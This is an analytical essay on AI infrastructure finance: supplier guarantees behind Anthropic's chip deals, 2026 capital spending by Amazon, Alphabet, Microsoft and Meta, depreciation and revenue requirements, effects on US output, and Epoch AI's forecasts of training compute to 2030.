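董 reports that in the $63 billion deal, Broadcom's maximum payment after a default is 72.5 percent of the unpaid lease amount minus the value of the racks. With $40 billion unpaid, Broadcom would owe up to $4 billion if the racks were worth $25 billion, and up to $19 billion if they were worth $10 billion. Anthropic would be most likely to default when customers were buying less AI. Fewer companies would then want used AI chips, so the racks would lose value just when investors needed them as collateral.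 Broadcom would also be selling fewer new chips, so it would have less income to cover its guarantees.

Broadcom's guarantees cover $29 billion in the first chip deal and around $42 billion in the second, so they could cost it about $71 billion if both deals had been fully drawn and the racks turned out to be worthless. Any rent notes it held would add to that. Broadcom considers it unlikely to have to pay on the second guarantee.

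Google is exposed in even more ways. It sells Anthropic chips and cloud services, owns part of the company, uses its models, guarantees the rent on Anthropic's data centers, and competes with it. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This protects Google, but Anthropic could lose the money when it needs it most. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that a supplier that is also a competitor could put its own computing needs first during a shortage.

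Supplier support therefore makes borrowing cheaper in good times. The underlying risk remains, but much of it moves from lenders, who could spread it over many industries, to a few companies whose own sales depend on AI. If one large developer defaulted, its suppliers would have to pay its lenders and might then be unable or unwilling to support another developer's purchases.

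## Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta: capital spending in 2026 and whether it can pay

Google can guarantee the rent on Anthropic's data centers because it has large, profitable businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have such businesses too. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier and about 21 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the figures from the companies' reports.

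| | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
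| Total | $210.2 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The growth rate given for Microsoft is the one that matches the total. Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Its cash spending was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The four companies have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter of the year to meet their plans.

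### From $97 billion to a trillion

The investment company Vanguard charts yearly spending by the largest cloud companies, with analysts' average forecasts to 2030. Vanguard doesn't name the companies, but they are probably Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, because its total for 2020 matches the total for those five in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

| Year | Capital expenditure |
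|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2021 | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion |

Spending fell slightly in 2023 and then grew fivefold in three years, or 72 percent a year. Forecasts of 2027 spending by the four companies alone are close to Vanguard's figure. The investment bank Jefferies put analysts' average forecast at $1.04 trillion in early November, according to 观点网's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald also thinks a trillion dollars is likely, because the companies have said they will spend considerably more than in 2026.

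A total of $1.04 trillion would be 42 percent above the midpoint of the plans for 2026, which is about half the growth rate of the past year. Analysts expect almost no growth after 2027. The analysts' longer-range forecasts deserve little weight, because the companies themselves raised their plans for 2026 by about an eighth between January and July.

### The share that goes to chips

Most of this money, but not all of it, is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the company's third-quarter spending. Adding the other three companies' total spending gives $183 billion. The amount for AI was probably lower, because some of the new data centers serve ordinary cloud customers.

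Equipment costs more than buildings. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networks, and 35 percent to data centers. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that equipment makes up two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If equipment made up two thirds to three quarters of the four companies' $183 billion, they spent $122 billion to $137 billion on it.

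Much of this money goes to Nvidia. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93 percent, or $108 billion, coming from data centers. Comparing this revenue with the four companies' spending doesn't show what share Nvidia receives, because Nvidia has many other customers, and Google and Amazon fill some of their servers with chips they designed themselves. Part of the growth in spending also reflects higher prices. Microsoft said its spending included higher memory and storage costs, and paying more for the same memory adds no computing capacity.

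### Orders, products and rivals

The simplest reason for the companies to build is that customers have already ordered more than the companies can deliver. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue grew 39.3 percent to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or 2.3 million a year, and that customers take up the capacity almost as quickly. AWS's backlog of signed contracts for services it hasn't yet delivered has more than doubled in a year to $578 billion, about three years of revenue at the current rate.

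Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had revenue of $33.2 billion, a figure the company had never published before (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, 2026). Microsoft's backlog for all commercial contracts rose 73 percent to $677 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Google Cloud grew fastest, with revenue up 103 percent to $30.7 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Its backlog had passed $500 billion by July (财联社, *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价*, 2026).

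The companies also need chips for their own products. Google's Gemini app has a billion users. Meta builds mainly for itself, and told investors that Muse, its family of AI models, takes a lot of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this would make Muse profitable once the products that use it have enough revenue. Meta has less evidence than the cloud companies that its spending will pay, because it is relying on revenue that has barely begun.

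Spending to avoid falling behind can make sense for each company even when the industry as a whole spends too much. Suppose two companies will split $100 billion of profit from AI equally if neither builds data centers. If only one spends $40 billion to build them, it wins all the business and keeps $60 billion. If both build, they split the profit equally again, and each keeps only $10 billion. Each company does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, together they are $80 billion worse off than if neither had. Jassy similarly told investors that Amazon has to invest to keep its leadership position, though he conceded that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years.

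### Depreciation over six years or three

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip and deducts a share from each year's profit. That yearly share is called depreciation. Suppose a company pays $100 billion for chips that earn $40 billion a year after running costs.

| | Written off over six years | Written off over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
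| Yearly profit in years 1 to 3 | $23.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Yearly profit in years 4 to 6 | $23.3 billion | $40.0 billion |
| Total profit over six years | $140 billion | $140 billion |

If the chips earn money for six years, the choice of schedule changes only when the profit is reported. If they are worthless after three, a company on the six-year schedule will have reported $70 billion of profit by then and must write off the remaining $50 billion of their cost at once, leaving a true profit of $20 billion.

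Alphabet depreciates servers and networks over six years and data centers over 7 to 40 years. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment, while its depreciation was $8.4 billion, up 49 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Most of that spending has therefore not yet reduced its reported profit. About $33 billion of it went to servers and networks, which will add $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. Depreciating them over three years instead would add $11 billion a year.

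The rise in H100 rents in 2026, four years after the chip's release, supports the longer schedule. An owner can profit from keeping an old chip as long as the rent exceeds the cost of running it. By Patel's figures, electricity for an H100 costs about 10 cents an hour. If rents fell by a third a year, in line with the improvement in new chips, they would take about eight years to fall from the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour to 10 cents. The cost of staff, repairs and space would make the chip unprofitable somewhat sooner.

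A shortage of electricity could considerably shorten a chip's useful life. If computation per watt keeps improving by 40 percent a year, a new chip will do 7.5 times as much with the same power after six years. A company that can't get more power for a site may therefore replace chips that still work. A six-year life is plausible as long as older chips remain in demand for work other than training frontier models. But high rents while chips are scarce are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn after supply has caught up.

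### Shrinking cash flow and nervous lenders

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, so a long delay between purchase and depreciation doesn't inflate it. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70 percent in a year, from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

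Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months, 29 percent more than the year before, but free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) attributes the fall to a $94.8 billion rise in purchases of property and equipment, which Amazon said were mainly for AI.

Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, but its finances were less strained than that figure suggests. Rijo calculates that changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes worsened cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Alphabet said it had spent part of the cash on inventory of the TPU systems it sells to customers and on a European Commission fine.

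In 2026, spending by the four companies and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. They therefore need more outside funding. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock. It has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started.

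Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as the companies' own debt. Meta is investing 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them starting in 2028 and 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such deals can put a lot of debt on the data centers even when the technology company appears to owe little, and make the total risk hard to see.

Lenders have begun to demand higher interest. Jefferies reported in November that credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, had widened markedly, and that insurance against default had become much more expensive. Its analyst Christopher Wood thinks AI capital spending may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Because the companies now depend more on borrowing, tighter credit could force them to slow their spending before weak demand does. But wider spreads alone don't show that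 lenders expect losses, because investors may also want a higher return for absorbing so much new debt so quickly.

The stock market's reaction in October is harder to interpret. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its results, losing $500 billion in market value, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent in late trading. But both companies had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Google Search revenue had grown 12 percent when analysts expected 15. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent in late trading despite its plan to spend $170 billion. Investors seem to have accepted heavy spending from a company whose other results were good.

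### Cloud growth and who placed the orders

The three cloud businesses together had revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter, about 56 percent more than a year earlier. Their profits grew too. Operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at AWS and from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud. Depreciation will increase, so their margins will be hard to maintain, but they can lose several points and still be very profitable.

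There is also little sign of idle capacity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers wanted at the time, whereas high chip rents in 2026 suggest a shortage.

The order backlogs of AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud total more than $1.7 trillion, over twice the four companies' planned spending for 2026. A few AI developers placed some of the largest orders, which makes the backlogs weaker evidence of demand than they appear. Anthropic's $121 billion of commitments to Google Cloud equal nearly a quarter of the $500 billion backlog it reported in July. Anthropic needs rapid revenue growth to pay for these commitments, so they add little independent evidence of what the final users of AI will pay.

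### How much revenue the spending needs

To earn a yearly return r on an asset that lasts n years, each dollar invested has to bring in

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

dollars a year after running costs. For a 10 percent return, this comes to 23 cents for equipment that lasts six years and 40 cents for equipment that lasts three. Buildings that last 20 years need 12 cents.

The table applies the formula to $730 billion, the midpoint of the spending planned for 2026. The calculation treats two thirds of that as spending on equipment and sets running costs, including staff and electricity, at 30 percent of revenue. It excludes taxes.

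| Life of the equipment | Income needed after running costs | Yearly revenue needed | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $140 billion | $200 billion | 27 cents |
| Four years | $182 billion | $260 billion | 36 cents |
| Three years | $224 billion | $320 billion | 44 cents |

At recent growth rates, the spending passes this test if equipment lasts six years, but not if it lasts three. Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $62 billion higher than a year earlier. Alphabet spent $160 billion over those four quarters, which works out to 39 cents of added annual revenue per dollar spent. AWS added about $52 billion. If AWS accounted for 65 to 79 percent of Amazon's spending, as it did in the last two quarters, it added 31 to 38 cents per dollar. At these rates, the equipment has to last between three and a half and five years to earn 10 percent.

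If running costs take 40 percent of revenue, the six-year requirement rises to 32 cents, which is more than the low estimate for AWS. Many of the chips that the companies paid for in recent months weren't yet earning anything, so the true return may be higher than the comparison suggests. But some of the new revenue came from ordinary cloud services and, at Google, from selling TPU systems outright, which inflates the return. The calculation also assumes that the equipment earns as much in its last year as in its first, which is unlikely because it will have to compete with newer chips.

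The spending planned for later years needs far more revenue. Vanguard's figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to $5.4 trillion. At 27 cents of additional annual revenue per dollar spent, that requires about $1.5 trillion more revenue a year. The investor Tunguz arrives at a similar figure, $1.35 trillion, up from roughly $150 billion today. Revenue would have to grow 55 percent a year to reach that level in five years, and it would then almost equal today's entire market for business software, about $1.4 trillion.

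The three cloud businesses are growing that fast now, but they would have to keep it up for five years. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue in five to ten years. Reaching it in five years would take 40 percent growth every year, compared with 18 percent if it took ten. For a company buying chips that last six years, the timing could decide whether the investment pays. The spending of 2026 therefore looks recoverable if demand stays strong, but the spending forecast for 2028 to 2030 looks recoverable only if AI becomes one of the largest industries in the world.

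### Effects on US output

The boom has added little to the US economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

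Imports explain nearly all of the difference. When an American company buys a server from abroad, the purchase counts as investment, but the import is subtracted, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, which accounts for about one percentage point of the 1.3. Trade data suggest the share may be higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.

The rise in AI stocks adds about the same amount, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. That brings the total gain in GDP to about 0.6 percent, and Furman estimates that unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result. Demand for data centers also competes with other uses of money and labor. In an economy already near full employment, this demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages home building. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data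 centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large." In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly completed in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity, and small, mixed effects on jobs. They think the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the evidence can't show how large the gains will eventually be.

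In Furman's model, a collapse would be mild. If the construction boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. But the model treats a bust as nearly the reverse of a boom, and real crashes often don't follow that pattern. It would probably miss much of the damage if a default by one large AI developer spread to its suppliers and lenders.

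### Railroads, fiber and chips

Furman puts current US spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, which is already more than was spent in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the country spent in any of its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. He assumes that companies will finish 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt, and start many more. Delays or cancellations would lower his projection.

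The historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026) that his research on the railroad boom of the 1870s is why the AI buildout frightens him. That boom also drew private investment of 2 to 3 percent of GDP, and it ended in the crash of 1873. The railroads transformed the economy, as their backers had promised, but many investors lost their money.

Railway track and fiber-optic cable stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for demand to grow. Only about a third of the spending on an AI data center goes to things that last that long, such as the building and its power supply. If demand arrived five years late, most of the chips bought in 2026 would be near the end of their useful lives.

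## Forecasts of training compute to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Epoch AI forecast training compute in 2030 by extending the recent trend. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by 4⁶, or 4,096, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI then checked whether any of four physical limits would stop the trend before 2030. It left open whether anyone would pay for the hardware, which it expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

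### Power, chips, data and delay

| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for one run | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
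| Delay in each training step | about 300 to 400 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3, or 6 gigawatts.

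On the supply side, it projected 90 GW of data centers in the United States by 2030, 60 GW of it for uses other than AI. If the largest developer had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80 percent of its share into one run, the run would get 8 GW, only slightly more than it needs.

Few places can supply 6 GW, so the run would probably have to span several sites. The sites would exchange their parameter adjustments once per training step. Signal travel time would add only about a tenth of a second to each step, even around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber. The volume of data is a bigger problem. Sending the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single fast network switch takes about five seconds per step, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to avoid this limit by laying more fiber and using many switches at once, at a small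 cost compared with that of the chips.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's middle projection, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chip production grows by 30 to 100 percent a year, as fast as manufacturers can add capacity for packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

The fourth limit is a delay that extra chips can't remove. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer, and the chips exchange results at every layer. The next step can't begin until the parameters have been updated. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges take about 400 microseconds per layer in a very large cluster. A balanced run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 820 trillion tokens, or about 14 million steps of 60 million tokens each. If the model had 300 layers, the delays would add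 up to 0.12 seconds per step and 19 days in total. That is manageable in a run of several months, but a run a hundred times as large would have longer delays because it would have more steps and more layers.

The estimate for data has by far the widest range, because it is unclear how much images and video can add to the stock of text. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It thought power might be easier to expand, though, because many companies can build power plants but few can make advanced chips.

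Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, similarly projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a thousandfold increase would bring the total to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion. According to the report, the trend could break if investors' mood or regulation changes, if chips or power run short, or if AI automates much of AI research.

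### The forecast after two years

GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run of 2026, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which almost exactly matches Epoch AI's 2024 projection. That projection starts from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 and, with fourfold annual growth, reaches about 9 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run has to keep growing about 3.5-fold a year.

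Training compute has grown much more slowly since Grok-3, which was well above the trend line. At the rate since then, 1.6-fold a year, the first run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come in about 2038. But the record is incomplete. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so any very large run at Anthropic is missing.

OpenAI wasn't using all the hardware it could have. It pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. If these were Blackwell chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100,000 of them would reach the estimated compute in about 109 days at 40 percent utilization, and would equal about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

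Epoch AI forecast what would be feasible, so the supply of power and chips is a better test of its forecast than the size of actual runs. Power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. In June 2026, Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a single site in 2030. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, two thirds of what Epoch AI had projected for all American AI data centers in 2030.

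The supply of chips is also ahead of the projection. By the end of 2025, customers worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the 2030 run needs. In 2026, that many would draw 17 GW and, at Colossus 2's estimated cost per H100-equivalent, cost about $640 billion. If the cost falls by a third a year and computation per watt improves by 40 percent a year, the same capacity will cost about $130 billion in 2030 and draw 4.4 GW. Buildings and power equipment won't become cheaper that fast, so the real cost would be higher, but still within the range Epoch AI gave.

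People disagree about what will limit training compute first. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, cites a report by the International Energy Agency and names power grids as the bottleneck. But the construction of Colossus 2 suggests that American companies can work around the grid more easily than they can get more memory and processors.

### Where fivefold growth comes from

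The compute of the largest run depends on how many chips exist, what share of them one developer uses for the run, and how long the run lasts. Leaving aside changes in utilization and numerical precision,

growth in training compute = growth in world capacity × growth in the run's share × growth in run length

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

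Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed capacity has grown faster than sales, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This can happen after a surge in sales, because each new quarter's sales are large compared with everything sold before. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate.

For training compute to grow 5-fold a year while world capacity grows 2.5-fold and run length 1.4-fold, the run's share of that capacity has to grow 1.43-fold a year (5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.4)). Once runs stop getting longer, the share has to double every year.

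### Why runs stop getting longer

The training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of hardware, and that runs will reach this length around May 2027 if the trend continues, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The reason is that a developer gives something up by starting early. Suppose a model has to be ready on a certain date. An earlier start gives the chips more time to work, but the developer has to commit to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length t is worth

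t × e^(−rt)

which is highest when t = 1/r. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain from better methods and a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper computation. Together they make a factor of 4.05, so r is ln 4.05, or 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Faster progress shortens the best training run. If methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would fall to less than five months, and developers would need nearly twice as many chips for a run of the same size.

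Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

### How long developers can take a larger share

Developers can make up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips, many of which they don't yet use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity, owned or rented, each leading developer used at the end of 2025.

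| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably more than 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | probably less than half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |
| World, in operation | 12 million to 16 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW two years earlier. The estimate of the world total depends on how long buyers take to install new chips. By these estimates, OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent, and all five developers together had less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems such as those that select advertisements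 and videos.

The two leading companies are growing faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The time they have left follows from

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(their growth ÷ world growth)

The table starts from a combined share of 20 percent at the end of 2025. The first row is Epoch AI's own example.

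| Growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | Growth in world compute | Years to a 40% share | Years to an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the two companies would be using 80 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. That share is hard to imagine while Google, Meta and Chinese developers are also buying chips, so growth would have to slow before then.

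A single training run can keep growing for longer, because it uses only a small part of its developer's chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5 percent of world capacity. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that one run could use at most about 26 percent, with one developer holding a third of the world's chips and using 80 percent of them for the run. If the share doubles every year, it will reach 26 percent in 3.4 years. Counting from GPT-6 Astra, that would be in early 2030, and the largest run would then use about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just above the 2024 forecast.

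That result depends on the two shares. GPT-6 Astra probably used less than 2 percent of world capacity, which would let fivefold growth last at least a few months longer. But if the largest developer never holds more than about 12.5 percent of the world's chips, the middle of the range for OpenAI, a run can't use more than 10 percent of the world's chips, and fivefold growth ends after two years. Developers also need chips to serve their users, whose demand for tokens has been growing much faster than supply.

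After that, the largest runs can't grow faster than the world's chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15 percent of the world's current annual output.

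### Longer waits for larger projects

Companies may slow down before they reach that point, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see results before they fund the next project. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model.

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Time needed |
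|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrades to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

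In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Allowing for longer waits, Epoch AI's best guess is 2035. The delay affects a company's total compute first, and training runs can keep growing for another year or two if the company takes chips away from other work.

Data centers have since been built faster than these estimates assumed. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects that to happen in January 2028. Chip factories are harder to speed up. Memory companies can't open much new capacity before late 2027 or 2028, however much developers offer to pay. The argument is therefore strongest for the last two rows of the table, and a developer spending tens of billions of dollars a year has already reached the first of those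 rows.

The argument also depends on investors waiting for each project to pay off, which they often didn't do in 2026. Anthropic signed $900.9 billion of commitments, most of them for equipment it will use years from now.

### When spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov makes a simpler argument in *Slowdown After 2028*. The systems used to train leading models became about 160 times as powerful from 2022 to 2026, growing 3.55-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest came from spending, which grew 2.35-fold a year. If spending keeps growing at that rate, a training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure impossible unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then.

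Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. Training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but at that slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050.

A commenter estimated a milder slowdown by looking at chip production instead of dollars. If the industry makes 1.3 times as much chip area each year and each unit of area becomes 1.2 times as fast, compute grows 1.56-fold a year even after the share of compute going to a single training run stops rising. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years. The commenter also suggested that chips should become cheaper as investment growth slowed, because the profit margin on them would collapse. Nesov replied that removing the margin altogether would save less than three years out of more than twenty.

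So far, spending has followed Nesov's path. That path implies a training system worth $52 billion to $66 billion in 2027, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have cost $58 billion by February of that year, although several companies share the site. Analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to level off after 2027, which is close to the condition Nesov describes.

The argument makes little difference to the forecast for 2030. Nesov's system of 2028 could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and two years of 1.4-fold annual growth would raise that to about 10²⁹, half of Epoch AI's forecast. There would also be enough chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly the growth that constant spending would buy, the world will have bought about 460 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. A training run on 20 million of them would use 4 percent.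 The forecasts differ much more about the 2030s, when neither the developers' share nor spending could keep growing.

### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model based on two assumptions to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect what AI can do. It measures ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time.

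The first is that the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A, which measures algorithmic progress. The second is that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments, and k, λ and β are positive constants. As methods improve, A^β grows and makes further progress harder. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow just as fast as A^β, so

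growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If E stops growing, progress in methods slowly dies out. More compute therefore helps twice, through larger training runs and through better methods.

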